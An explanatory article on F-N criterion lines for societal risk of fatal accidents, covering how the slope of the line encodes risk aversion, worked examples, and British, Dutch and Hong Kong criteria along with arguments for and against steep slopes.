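# The slope of F-N criterion lines, risk aversion and inconsistent judgements of tolerability

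## What an F-N criterion line is and what its slope does

An F-N curve is a graph of the risk of fatal accidents from a hazardous system, such as a chemical plant, a dam or a railway. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, n, and the vertical axis shows F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, because the frequencies and death tolls range over several powers of ten. An F-N criterion line is a limit drawn on the same graph. A system passes if its curve never rises above the line, and otherwise fails. The line falls from left to right, so it allows large accidents less often than small ones. Its slope sets how much less often, and engineers, regulators and decision theorists disagree about what the slope should be.

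Regulators use such lines to limit societal risk, the risk of accidents with many victims, which they treat separately from the risk to any one person. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, explains the difference with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. An owner might accept that risk. The fault would kill an average of 0.01 people a year if there were 1,000 such cars and 100 if there were 10 million, although the risk from each car is the same.

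### Building the curve and reading it

TU Delft's *Risk Curve* gives the example of a system with two types of accident. One kills 10 people and happens at a frequency of 0.01 a year. The other kills 100 people and happens at 0.001 a year. The curve is easiest to build from the right. No accident kills more than 100 people, so F(n) is zero beyond 100. For any n from 11 to 100, only the larger accident kills at least n people, so F(n) is 0.001. For any n from 1 to 10, both accidents do, so F(n) is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. The resulting curve is a staircase with two steps.

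Its height at a given death toll is the frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. In this system, accidents that kill 50 or more people happen once in 1,000 years. Accidents that kill 100 or more have the same frequency, because no accident in the example kills between 50 and 99.

The curves are also useful for comparing systems. According to TU Delft, the most famous chart of them came from a risk analysis for a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay, where an earthquake could have damaged large tanks on soft ground. The client had to convince the regulator that the design was safe enough, so the project team compared the site's calculated risk with that of other engineering works around the world. This assumes that society accepts the risks of existing works.

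F(n) is the cumulative frequency of accidents with n or more deaths. The frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths is written f(n), and f(n) = F(n) − F(n+1). The two have different slopes, so it is easy to make mistakes when comparing slopes from different charts. Suppose a system has the F-N curve F(n) = L/n, a straight line of slope −1 on logarithmic axes. Then f(n) = L/n − L/(n+1) = L/(n(n+1)), which is very nearly L/n² for large n. A chart of exact frequencies for the same system therefore has a slope of about −2. In general, a cumulative slope of −a corresponds to an exact-frequency slope close to −(a+1).

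O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the measures a regulator might choose. Separate points for each accident and its frequency contain the most information, but sensible criteria are hard to apply to them. One reason is that the points depend on how finely an analyst divides the accidents. If the analyst splits one accident with 100 deaths into ten variants with between 96 and 105 deaths, each point drops to a tenth of the original frequency, while the cumulative curve barely changes. Cox and Baybutt (1982), in *Limit Lines for Risk*, favoured a cumulative limit because, with a suitable shape, it can take account of average risk, single high-risk accidents, how fast probability falls as consequences grow, and frequent small accidents.

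They contrasted it with Farmer's line, an older limit from nuclear safety, which in their view restricts individual accident sequences. *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk* (Munera and Yadigaroglu, 1986) instead interprets Farmer's line as a probability density, the continuous counterpart of f(n). The area under it is then proportional to probability, whereas the area under a cumulative curve is generally proportional to the expected harm. A slope is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of graph it belongs to, and all slopes from here on are those of cumulative curves.

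### The criterion line and the ALARP band

The usual criterion line has the formula

C(n) = L/n^a

where C(n) is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with n or more deaths, L is the frequency allowed at n = 1, and a sets the steepness. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line of slope −a. The rule for passing is that F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n. With a = 1, ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. With a = 2, ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

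In *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, Evans and Høj (2023) turn the verdict into a number, the intolerability score v, which is the largest value of F(n)/C(n) over all n. The system passes if v is at most 1. Geometrically, v is the factor by which the whole line must be shifted up or down, without tilting it, to just touch the curve. For the two-accident system and the line C(n) = 0.1/n, only the right-hand end of each step needs checking, because the line falls while the step stays level. At n = 10, the limit is 0.01 and F(n) is 0.011, a ratio of 1.1. At n = 100, both are 0.001, a ratio of 1. So v is 1.1, and the system fails because F(n) exceeds the limit at 10 deaths.

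Regulators commonly use two lines. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes them as dividing the graph into an intolerable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom and a band between them where the operator must look for further ways to reduce the risk. The duty that applies in this band is called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". In the consultancy Risktec's scheme, a risk at the top of the band is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. A risk lower in the band is tolerable if reducing it would simply cost more than the improvement is worth.

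The standard is a legal one, and the courts have said little about it. HSE treats *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* as the key case. The Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine, and held that the risk has to be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it. *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand from a Norwegian university, reports that HSE favours safety in this comparison by calling for the value of preventing a death to be multiplied by 10 when a risk is close to the upper limit. The slides also distinguish accepting a risk, which means taking it more or less as it is, from tolerating it, which means living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. A system that falls below the upper line has therefore been shown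 only to have a tolerable risk, which its operator must still review and reduce where possible.

### Slope and anchor point are separate choices

Defining a criterion line requires a slope and a point for the line to pass through, called the anchor point. TU Delft puts the anchor point at one death, so that the anchor is L itself, and adds a third choice, whether to cut the line off at some frequency or death toll. *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use safety planning?* (Schaerlaekens, 2025) describes a Flemish criterion with such a cut-off, under which a plant that exceeds a maximum number of casualties fails however small the probability.

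British practice has put the anchor at a larger accident. O'Donnell reports a scheme of comparison lines based on established anchor points, among them HSE's figure of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. A line of slope −1 through that point has L = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so it also passes through 100 deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year. Keep that second point fixed and tilt the line around it:

| Deaths (n or more) | Allowed yearly frequency, slope −1 | Allowed yearly frequency, slope −2 |
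|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 (once a year) |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The steeper line is stricter to the right of the anchor, by a factor of ten at 1,000 deaths, and more lenient to the left, by a factor of ten at 10 deaths and a hundred at one death. A plant whose only type of accident kills 10 people once in 200 years has five times the accident frequency allowed by the line of slope −1, but half that allowed by the line of slope −2. The reverse is true of a plant whose only type of accident kills 1,000 people once in 200,000 years. The first plant kills 0.05 people a year on average and the second 0.005, so the steeper line allows only the plant with ten times the expected deaths.

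None of this happens if the anchor is at one death. Two lines that both start from 1 in 100 at n = 1 meet nowhere else, and the steeper one is stricter at every larger number of deaths. At 100 deaths, for example, it could allow 1 in 1,000,000 where the other allows 1 in 10,000. Steeper always means stricter only under that convention, so an argument that a steep line is too demanding, or that a shallow one is too permissive, may really be about L.

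In practice, other limits can restrict the small accidents that a steep line would allow to happen often. TU Delft gives a hypothetical example for Dutch dike rings, which are areas enclosed by flood defences, using an F-N line with a slope of −2. The separate limit on individual risk is the most stringent in areas where a flood would kill between 1 and 10 people, while the F-N line is the most stringent where a flood could kill large numbers.

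### Disutility, and why the slope looks like an exponent

To say what a slope expresses, one needs a measure of how bad an accident is. Decision theorists call it disutility, written d(n) for an accident with n deaths. A common choice is d(n) = n^b, which gives an accident with one death a disutility of 1. The exponent b then describes an attitude:

- With b = 1, one accident with 100 deaths is exactly as bad as 100 accidents with one death each. This attitude is risk-neutral.
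- With b above 1, the single large accident is worse. At b = 2 it is as bad as 10,000 accidents with one death each. This attitude is risk-averse, or catastrophe-averse.
- With b below 1, the single large accident is less bad than the 100 small ones. At b = 0.5 it is only as bad as 10 of them. This attitude is risk-prone.

The expected disutility of a system is its yearly average of d(n), with each accident size weighted by its frequency. One can compute it straight from the F-N curve. Start from the exact frequencies, replace f(n) by F(n) − F(n+1), and regroup the terms, taking d(0) as zero and summing over all n from 1 upwards:

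expected disutility = sum of f(n)·d(n) = sum of F(n)·[d(n) − d(n−1)]

The regrouping is easier to follow for a single accident that kills m people, which contributes its frequency to F(n) at every n from 1 to m. The contribution at n = 1 is weighted by d(1) − d(0), the one at n = 2 by d(2) − d(1), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so the weights add up to d(m), the weight the accident should have.

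When d(n) = n, every charge equals 1 and the formula shrinks to the sum of F(n). That sum is the expected number of deaths per year, and it is also the area under the F-N curve. In the two-accident system the area is 10 × 0.011 plus 90 × 0.001, which comes to 0.2 deaths a year. Multiplying each death toll by its own frequency gives the same answer: 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2. (The area has to be measured on ordinary axes. On logarithmic ones the eye gets it badly wrong.)

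When d(n) = n², the charges are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so the right-hand part of the curve counts for more. The same system has an expected disutility of 11, of which the 10-death accidents supply 1 and the 100-death accidents supply 10. Each type supplied half under the risk-neutral measure. Changing only b therefore makes the case for spending money on the larger accident first much stronger.

Suppose a system has only one type of accident, which kills m people at frequency f. F(n) then equals f up to m and zero beyond. The ratio of F(n) to C(n) is f·n^a/L up to m, so it is highest at n = m, and the system's curve just touches the criterion line when f·m^a = L. In the table, the points for slope −2 (10 deaths at 1 in 100, 100 deaths at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 deaths at 1 in 1,000,000) all give f·m² = 1, and those for slope −1 all give f·m = 0.01. When d(n) = n^a, f·m^a is also the system's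 expected disutility. For such a system, a criterion line of slope −a therefore limits expected disutility with exponent a to L, which is why engineers call a slope of −1 risk-neutral and a slope of −2 risk-averse.

A steeper slope greatly increases the weight given to each death in a large accident. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, expressed this weight in money, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for a death in an accident with one victim. Each death in a 100-death accident is then valued at 7 million francs at slope −1, 700 million at slope −2 and 70 billion at slope −3.

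*Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the attitude built into such criteria is weaker than risk aversion as decision theory commonly defines it. The usual definition requires each further death to add more disutility than the one before, whereas a line steeper than −1 requires only that the average disutility per death rise as accidents get larger. The study concluded that a curve of varying slope would express the same attitude as a straight line, provided it stayed steeper than −1 throughout.

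The other limit is more serious, because the match between slope and exponent was derived for accidents of a single size, and real systems have accidents of many sizes. With the line C(n) = 0.1/n, each of the two earlier accident types alone causes 0.1 expected deaths a year and scores exactly 1. Together they cause 0.2 expected deaths a year, but the score v rises only to 1.1, because it depends on the single worst ratio, while expected disutility adds up across accident types.

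Some writers defend a slope of −1 because they think a death should count the same however many other people die in the accident. Others want a steeper line because they think a large accident is worse than its death toll alone suggests, or that the public sees it that way. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to using a line of any slope because it can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. They want regulators to minimise expected disutility instead.

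## The case for a slope of −1

Supporters of a slope of −1 hold that a death is equally bad no matter how many other people die in the same accident, so they object to the extra weight that a steeper line gives to large accidents. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) reports that many people consider this extra weight irrational at best and morally repugnant at worst, because it values a life differently depending on whether the person dies alone or in a group.

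In practice, safety budgets are finite, so giving extra weight to large accidents moves money away from measures that would save more people.

### A choice between two safety measures

Suppose an official can afford one of two measures that cost the same. Measure A prevents 12 deaths a year, each in a separate accident. Measure B prevents a type of accident that kills 100 people once every ten years on average, which amounts to 10 deaths a year. An official who counts every death equally picks A because it prevents two more deaths a year on average.

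Suppose the official measures harm by the disutility n^b. A prevents 12 units a year whatever the exponent, because each of its accidents has a disutility of 1. B prevents 100^b/10 units a year. The two are equal when 100^b = 120, which gives b = log 120 / log 100, or about 1.04. At that exponent, each death in the large accident counts as about 1.2 single deaths, so the 10 deaths a year that B prevents have the same disutility as the 12 that A prevents. Above it, the official picks B and saves two fewer people a year.

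The threshold is this low because the two measures are nearly equal. If A prevented 20 deaths a year, the official would switch to B at an exponent of about 1.15. But the exponents engineers associate with steep lines are much higher. At b = 1.5 the official would choose B over a measure that prevented 99 single deaths a year, and at b = 2 over one that prevented 999.

These are averages, and B's results vary a lot from decade to decade. If the large accidents occur independently, there is a 37% chance that none would have happened in a given decade, in which case B saves nobody. There is a 26% chance of two or more, in which case B saves at least 200 people and probably saves more than A does. An official who chooses A will therefore sometimes save fewer people than B would have, though this becomes less likely over many years and many such choices.

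A criterion line only passes or fails systems, but it still affects spending because the operator of a failing plant has to pay for improvements. A steep line can direct that spending to the plant with fewer expected deaths, as in the earlier example of two plants. A line with a slope of −1 cannot do this when each plant has a single type of accident.

### What officials owe the public

Lichtenstein, Gregory and Slovic argued in an unpublished 1988 draft, which Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, that officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible and should therefore be risk-neutral. They generally favoured public input into decisions about risk, but suggested that an official might sometimes go against public opinion in good conscience. On this view, the case for a slope of −1 does not depend on what people prefer. The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi took a similar position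 in 1990, proposing lives saved as the standard for a system that, they argued, overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers.

Some supporters go further and hold a government responsible for the people who die because it did not buy the cheapest life-saving measures first. Linnerooth-Buyer objects that virtually all spending, public or private, uses money that could have saved lives, so the principle would rule out any programme that does not lengthen life. This is a good objection to a duty to maximise lives saved across all spending. It has much less force in the choice between A and B, where the official has already set the money aside for safety and both measures buy the same thing.

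Economists have another route to risk neutrality, which starts from what people would pay for their own safety. Linnerooth-Buyer sets it out with a group of 1,000 people who face one of three risks:

- Each person separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.
- There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 chance of dying.
- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 die together.

Each of the three risks has one expected death and gives every member of the group the same 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If people care only about their own chance of survival, and nobody else would pay to protect them, they will pay the same amount to remove any of the three. Adding up the payments then gives a risk-neutral valuation.

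Linnerooth-Buyer argues that the result comes entirely from those two assumptions, not from cost-benefit analysis as such. People also care about how they die, and their relatives would pay something too. The cost-benefit argument is therefore weaker than the moral one, because it makes the slope depend on people's preferences, which experiments might show to differ from those assumed.

The US Department of Transportation took a risk-neutral position in a dispute with New York City, which had banned large road shipments of radioactive material in 1976. Five years later the department allowed such shipments nationwide, partly to override local bans. A study by Sandia National Laboratories had put the most lethal credible accident at 5 early deaths and 1,800 later deaths from cancer, with a probability of around one in a million, which gives about 0.002 expected deaths. The department declined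 to regulate merely to relieve public concern that it considered unjustified. A district court sided with the city, reasoning that some consequences are so grave that they are significant if they are credible at all. An appeals court reversed the decision, but held only that the department had not abused its discretion.

The Sandia estimate left out sabotage, which another report crudely estimated could cause up to a million cancer deaths. Even if sabotage on that scale had a probability of only one in 100 million, it would add 0.01 expected deaths, about five times as many as the accident. A risk-neutral official should still consider very unlikely disasters, because an estimate that leaves out the worst of them can be badly wrong.

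### Official criteria

The best-known British figure behind a slope of −1 is a single point, 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed it as the tolerable limit for a whole industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one site. For other death tolls, HSE referred readers to separate work on how to extrapolate.

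The level came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed the reports on the risk, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the resulting criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also warned that its criteria in general were guidelines to interpret with common sense.

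HSE wrote *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* for inspectors who assess sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). It assumed there that the 50-death point lay on a line of slope −1, and noted that its risk policy unit had confirmed this. It also told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths rather than an older index that gave extra weight to large accidents, because research had questioned such weights. The guidance gives the upper boundary as 75,000, evidently in millionths of a death a year, since summing 0.01/n from 1 to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075.

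Limiting expected deaths directly is arguably the more natural choice for someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a paper from the consultancy Risktec, gives some reasons for using this measure: it is a single number, non-specialists can understand it, and an analyst needs it anyway to work out the cost of saving a life. But the measure does not show how frequency varies with accident size, and it often favours whichever design has the fewest staff. Lewis described formal limits on it as extremely rare, perhaps unknown. He also found that regulators' upper F-N lines differed by a factor of more than 100, so agreement on the slope would still leave much to settle about the anchor point.

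HSE has since withdrawn the COMAH guidance, but the status of the 50-death point is less clear. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was turning the framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* into web pages and did not intend to change the principles. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives. In 2026 HSE stated on its website that the framework had not changed and that it still relied on it, but that the framework is not guidance for the companies it regulates. Neither statement mentions the 50-death figure, which is best described as part of a framework still in use and was never a rule that a plant must meet in all circumstances. Industry nevertheless relies on the document. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, describe it as widely used to set the boundaries of tolerable risk, though they find it clearer on individual risk than on societal risk.

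Hong Kong has a complete criterion for potentially hazardous installations, which include large stores of petroleum gas, chlorine and explosives. It is in the Hong Kong Planning Department's *Hong Kong Planning Standards and Guidelines*, which was still current in September 2026. Its F-N chart has two lines with an ALARP region between them, and both lines fall by a factor of ten for every tenfold rise in deaths. A committee of officials uses the criterion to judge installations and proposals to build near them. Where an existing installation exceeds the guidelines, the committee considers measures to reduce the risk. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Risk Management of Potentially Hazardous Installations* says the ALARP requirement has led to such measures in practice.

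The Hong Kong criterion is risk-neutral only up to 1,000 deaths, where the Hong Kong Planning Department adds a vertical cut-off that extends down to a frequency of 1 in a billion years. An installation that could kill 1,001 people once in 100 million years would fail, although its expected deaths are only 0.00001 a year. *The Environment*, a Hong Kong government text from when the guidelines were still provisional, describes the approach as "risk aversion" but explains the term as a lower acceptable frequency for accidents with worse consequences. Every falling line has that property, including one of slope −1.

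The wide use of F-N charts in dam safety is not evidence for a slope of −1, or for any other slope. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal, F-N charts are the most widely used societal criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk when making decisions about dams. The US Bureau of Reclamation instead uses f-N charts, which do not accumulate frequencies. HSE's 50-death point also cannot simply be applied to dams, because of HSE's warning about burst dams.

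### Where concern about disasters belongs

A disaster that kills 100 people can cause public outcry, bring down officials and destroy trust in a regulator, while 100 separate deaths usually do not. A line of slope −1 gives these effects no weight. Its supporters accept that they are a real concern but want to deal with them in the ALARP judgement or in an explicit estimate of the wider harm.

British guidance contains a version of this reply for ALARP. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* repeats advice from HSE's solicitor that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect societal risk, meaning "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Suppose a plant has one type of accident, which would kill 100 people and happens once in 20,000 years. The plant passes the line of slope −1 and has 0.005 expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2008 value of about £1.65 million for preventing a death, a measure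 that removed the risk would be worth £8,250 a year. With the suggested upper multiplier of 10, the operator might have to spend up to £82,500 a year. Slope −2 implies a weight of 100 on each death in such an accident, which would raise the figure to £825,000 a year.

This caps the extra weight and lets inspectors consider each case separately, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument for equal value. If an inspector raises the multiplier because the deaths would occur together, the operator spends more to prevent each death in a large accident than in a small one, just as it would under a steeper line. A factor of 10 for a 100-death accident corresponds to b = 1.5. Relying on ALARP could also have little effect in practice, since HSE's policy at the time of the COMAH guidance was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

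Estimating the wider harm separately fits the risk-neutral position better, because it does not change the value placed on each death. The same guidance allows the benefits of a safety measure to include avoiding clean-up costs, lost assets and higher insurance premiums. These losses can be very large even when nobody dies, in which case an exponent on the death toll would give them no weight. The 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot, for example, injured more than 40 people and killed none, yet the inquiry put its economic impact at £1 billion, according to HSE.

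HSE lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator as harms that are difficult to put into numbers, but a rough estimate can still change a decision. Measure A saves two more lives a year than measure B, worth £33 million over ten years at £1.65 million per life. If the one large accident expected in that time would do over £33 million more damage besides deaths than the 120 small ones, an official who counts every death equally should choose B.

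## The case for a slope steeper than −1

Supporters of a steeper line think that the same number of deaths does more harm in one disaster than when spread over many accidents. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a 1981 University of California, Los Angeles, report by Griesmeyer and Okrent, gives a practical reason for treating catastrophes separately. Society can usually plan for large losses that stay about the same from year to year, but a catastrophe also puts its ability to recover in doubt. A country with 1,000 road deaths a year can plan its hospitals and emergency services around that number. If an accident kills 1,000 people in one town in one night, the dead may include the doctors and firefighters the survivors need.

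Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, gave a statistical reason for a steeper slope. Road crashes are so frequent that the number each year is close to the expected number, so authorities can use the expected number to plan hospitals. The expected harm from a very rare accident never occurs. Their example, from a German reactor safety study, was an accident with a dose of 420 million man-rem (the sum of the doses to everyone exposed) and a probability of 2 in 100 billion per reactor per year. The expected dose is 0.008 man-rem a year, but the actual dose is either zero or 420 million. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is about 1,900 man-rem, or 220,000 times the expected dose.

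Beninson and Lindell concluded that the average is a poor basis for decisions at such low probabilities. They wrote that most authors agreed that large consequences should then be given more weight, for example by raising them to a power greater than 1.

Someone who counts every death equally can accept these figures and still reject the exponent, because a large standard deviation means that the result is hard to predict, not that it is worse on average. Even for 25 reactors over 30 years, the standard deviation is 8,000 times the average, so combining many reactors does not make the result much more predictable. But a regulator cannot use this ratio to choose between an exponent of 1.1 and one of 3.

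### Farmer's line

In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per nuclear reactor per year, along with an early steep limit line for judging particular accidents. The line set an acceptable frequency for each size of accident, measured by the radioactive iodine-131 released. Griesmeyer and Okrent give its slope as −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer.

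Other writers have described the slope of Farmer's line as −1. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) attributes this to the two diagrams in Farmer's paper. One illustrates the general idea with a slope of −1, and the other shows the line he proposed, which has a slope of −1.5. Later British papers gave the line a slope of −1.

Farmer's slope is also hard to compare with those of F-N lines, because his line was not clearly cumulative. Beninson and Lindell thought it could reasonably be applied to a whole reactor only as a cumulative limit, but they could then see no obvious reason for its slope. If the line is a probability density, as Munera and Yadigaroglu argued, its slope of −1.5 corresponds to a cumulative slope of only −0.5, which is flatter than the risk-neutral line. British analysts who later applied the line grouped accidents into tenfold ranges of release. The slope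 then remains −1.5 when the frequencies are added up, because frequency falls by the same factor from each range to the next. In any case, the horizontal axis shows iodine, and deaths need not rise in proportion to it. Farmer's line is therefore an early example of a steep limit but poor evidence for any exponent on deaths.

To find out whether safety professionals shared Farmer's attitude, Momal asked colleagues at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN how much they would have to reduce an accident's probability to halve its risk. A risk-neutral person would halve the probability, while Farmer's line implies dividing it by about 2.8. At most 30% of the 37 completed questionnaires showed risk neutrality throughout, and the other answers tended to show more risk aversion than Farmer's line. But the respondents found the questions extremely difficult, and many seemed to use a simple rule,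 such as squaring the number in the question, so their answers are weak evidence for a steep line.

### Exponents of 3, 2 and 1.2

Other proposals applied an exponent to the number of deaths directly. Richard Wilson, a physicist, proposed in 1975 that N deaths in one accident should count as N² single deaths. Ferreira and Slesin suggested N³ a year later, and Griesmeyer and Okrent favoured a much milder exponent of 1.2. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the societal impact of fatal accidents*, discuss these proposals alongside their own experiments on how people judge accidents. The exponents lead to very different weights:

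| Deaths in one accident | Equivalent single deaths, exponent 1.2 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 251 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 3,981 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Ferreira and Slesin inferred their exponent from records of how often accidents of different sizes happen. The inference assumes that society has already adjusted its safety spending to match its values. On that assumption, if large accidents are much rarer than small ones, society must have been willing to do much more to prevent them.

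Griesmeyer, Simpson and Okrent acknowledged in *Use of risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria* that accident records and surveys both point to an aversion to large accidents. But Griesmeyer and Okrent argued in their 1981 report that society's preferences are hard to deduce from such records, because the level of a risk also depends on how easy and how costly it is to control. Physical limits affect the records too. A coach with 50 seats cannot crash and kill 51 passengers, whether or not society is averse to large accidents.

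A simple model shows how serious this objection is. Suppose that each halving of the frequency of n-death accidents costs k(n), and that society keeps paying until the next reduction would cost more than the harm it prevents. The frequency then settles at a level proportional to k(n)/d(n), where d(n) is the disutility of the accident. If the cost is the same for every accident size, a frequency that falls as 1/n³ implies a disutility proportional to n³. But the frequency would fall just as steeply if society were risk-neutral, with a disutility proportional to n, and the cost fell as 1/n². The cost could well fall with size, because there are few places where one accident can reach 1,000 people, so making all of them safer costs less in total. We can therefore infer only the ratio of cost to disutility from the accident record.

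Griesmeyer and Okrent add that the level of a risk depends on how aware the public is of it and on how much political power the people who benefit have compared with those who bear the risk. They also question whether people accepted past risks at all, or knew enough about them for their acceptance to mean much.

Supporters of the 1.2 exponent based it on society's reduced ability to recover after a disaster, so their argument does not depend on accident records. Each death in a 100-death accident counts as about 2.5 single deaths, and each death in a 1,000-death accident as about 4. These modest weights can still change decisions. In the earlier choice between two safety measures, an official using this exponent would prevent one 100-death accident every ten years rather than 12 single deaths a year. The official would switch only if the other measure prevented more than 25 single deaths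 a year.

The argument from recovery supports extra weight for disasters better than it supports this particular formula. An exponent of 1.2 adds weight at the same rate throughout the scale, so ten deaths in one accident count as 16 single deaths, although a country recovers from that accident as easily as from ten separate deaths. If the concern is loss of resilience, the extra weight should be almost zero up to some accident size and then rise sharply, with a lower threshold for a small town than for a large country. A criterion based on resilience would have a slope near −1 for small accidents and a steeper one for large accidents. Okrent and Whipple had proposed a similarly flexible approach in 1977, which was to tax hazardous activities on their remaining risk, with a modest surcharge for large accidents, and to decide case by case on any activity that could cause a very large disaster.

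### Steep criteria for buildings and chemical plants

In 1977 CIRIA, a British research association for the construction industry, proposed a criterion in which the allowed risk of a structure's failure was inversely proportional to the number of people expected in or near it, as with a slope of −1. CIRIA then multiplied this risk by a "social criterion factor", which was 0.05 for homes and offices but 0.005 for dams and places of assembly. A dam with 1,000 people nearby would therefore have to be 100 times less likely to fail than an office building with 100 people, the same ratio as a slope of −2 would give. CIRIA observed that society had spent disproportionate amounts on preventing large failures, and suggested a spending limit to control this aversion to such failures.

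The Dutch criterion for industrial sites such as chemical plants has a slope of −2. According to TU Delft, it limits the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths to 0.001/n², which is 1 in 100,000 for 10 or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 or more. The criterion applies to the risk that a single facility poses to people outside it. TU Delft attributes the slope to public aversion to large numbers of deaths.

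At 50 deaths the Dutch line allows a frequency of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000. The slope accounts for only part of this difference. A line of slope −1 through HSE's point allows ten times the Dutch frequency at one death, and the steeper Dutch slope multiplies that ratio by 50 at 50 deaths. The two criteria also have different purposes, since HSE's figure is an outer limit for a whole industrial activity.

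The Dutch line is a reference value. An authority can accept a facility above the line if it explains why, and must also justify accepting one below it. TU Delft's description of the criterion does not cover the Dutch Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, so it is a better guide to the policy behind the line than to the line's current legal status.

Vrijling and colleagues developed another argument for a slope of −2 in work connected with a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences. Their rule, which TU Delft sets out, limits a combination of two quantities for the whole country:

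expected deaths per year + k × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

The proposed value of k is 3. The factor β is larger for voluntary risks, with values of 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory.

A system that kills one person once in 100 years and one that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. (TU Delft gives about 0.1 for both, because its formula leaves out a square.) With k = 3, the left side of the rule is about 0.31 for the first system and 3.01 for the second.

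If an accident kills N people and has a small yearly probability P, the standard deviation of yearly deaths is very nearly N√P. This is much larger than the expected deaths, NP, so the rule is almost the same as a limit on kN√P. To stay within that limit, P must fall as 1/N², which is a slope of −2. TU Delft calls k a risk aversion index, but changing k only moves the line up or down. The slope comes from the decision to measure risk by the standard deviation.

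For a given number of similar, independent sites, the rule implies a limit for each site. With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, the limit is exactly the Dutch line, 0.001/N². However, this value of β lies between those listed for factories and for floods, and the factory value of 0.01 would give a line nine times stricter. The rule can therefore reproduce the Dutch criterion, but the agreement does not independently justify the criterion. The values of β also come from accident statistics, on the assumption that these show what society accepts, so they face the same objection as Ferreira and Slesin's exponent.

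A very low limit is also hard to check, because no one can observe one plant for long enough to confirm that a disaster happens less than once in 10 million years. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Bowen, who proposed a general British risk criterion in 1975, opposed lower frequency limits for disasters for this reason. He preferred to keep the same limit but demand much greater confidence that the plant met it. He argued that after a disaster it would be hard to tell whether people had been unlucky or had accepted an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk. His proposal addresses the worry about errors in the analysis, but not the argument that a disaster is worse than its death toll.

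### An argument that a risk-neutral regulator can accept

There is also a case for a steeper line that gives no extra weight to large accidents. Suppose a regulator cares only about expected deaths and uses the line L/n. Consider a system whose F-N curve follows this line exactly up to N deaths, the largest accident it can have. The system passes. Its expected deaths are the sum of F(n):

L × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N) ≈ L × (ln N + 0.58)

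This sum has no upper limit. Each tenfold increase in the largest possible accident adds about 2.3L expected deaths a year, and the system still passes. With a slope of −2, the sum is L × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/N²), which stays below 1.65L however large N is. The table gives the expected deaths that each line permits, in multiples of L:

| Largest possible accident | Slope −1 | Slope −1.2 | Slope −2 |
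|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.55 |
| 100 deaths | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 deaths | 7.5 | 4.3 | 1.64 |
| 1,000,000 deaths | 14.4 | 5.3 | 1.64 |
| No limit | Unlimited | 5.6 | 1.64 |

This matters because the size of the worst accident is often one of the least certain numbers in a risk analysis. If analysts cannot tell whether the worst accident would kill 1,000 people or 100,000, a regulator using a line with a slope of −1 does not know whether it permits 7.5L or 12.1L expected deaths. With a slope of −2, the uncertainty makes almost no difference, so the regulator can limit expected deaths without first settling how bad the worst accident could be.

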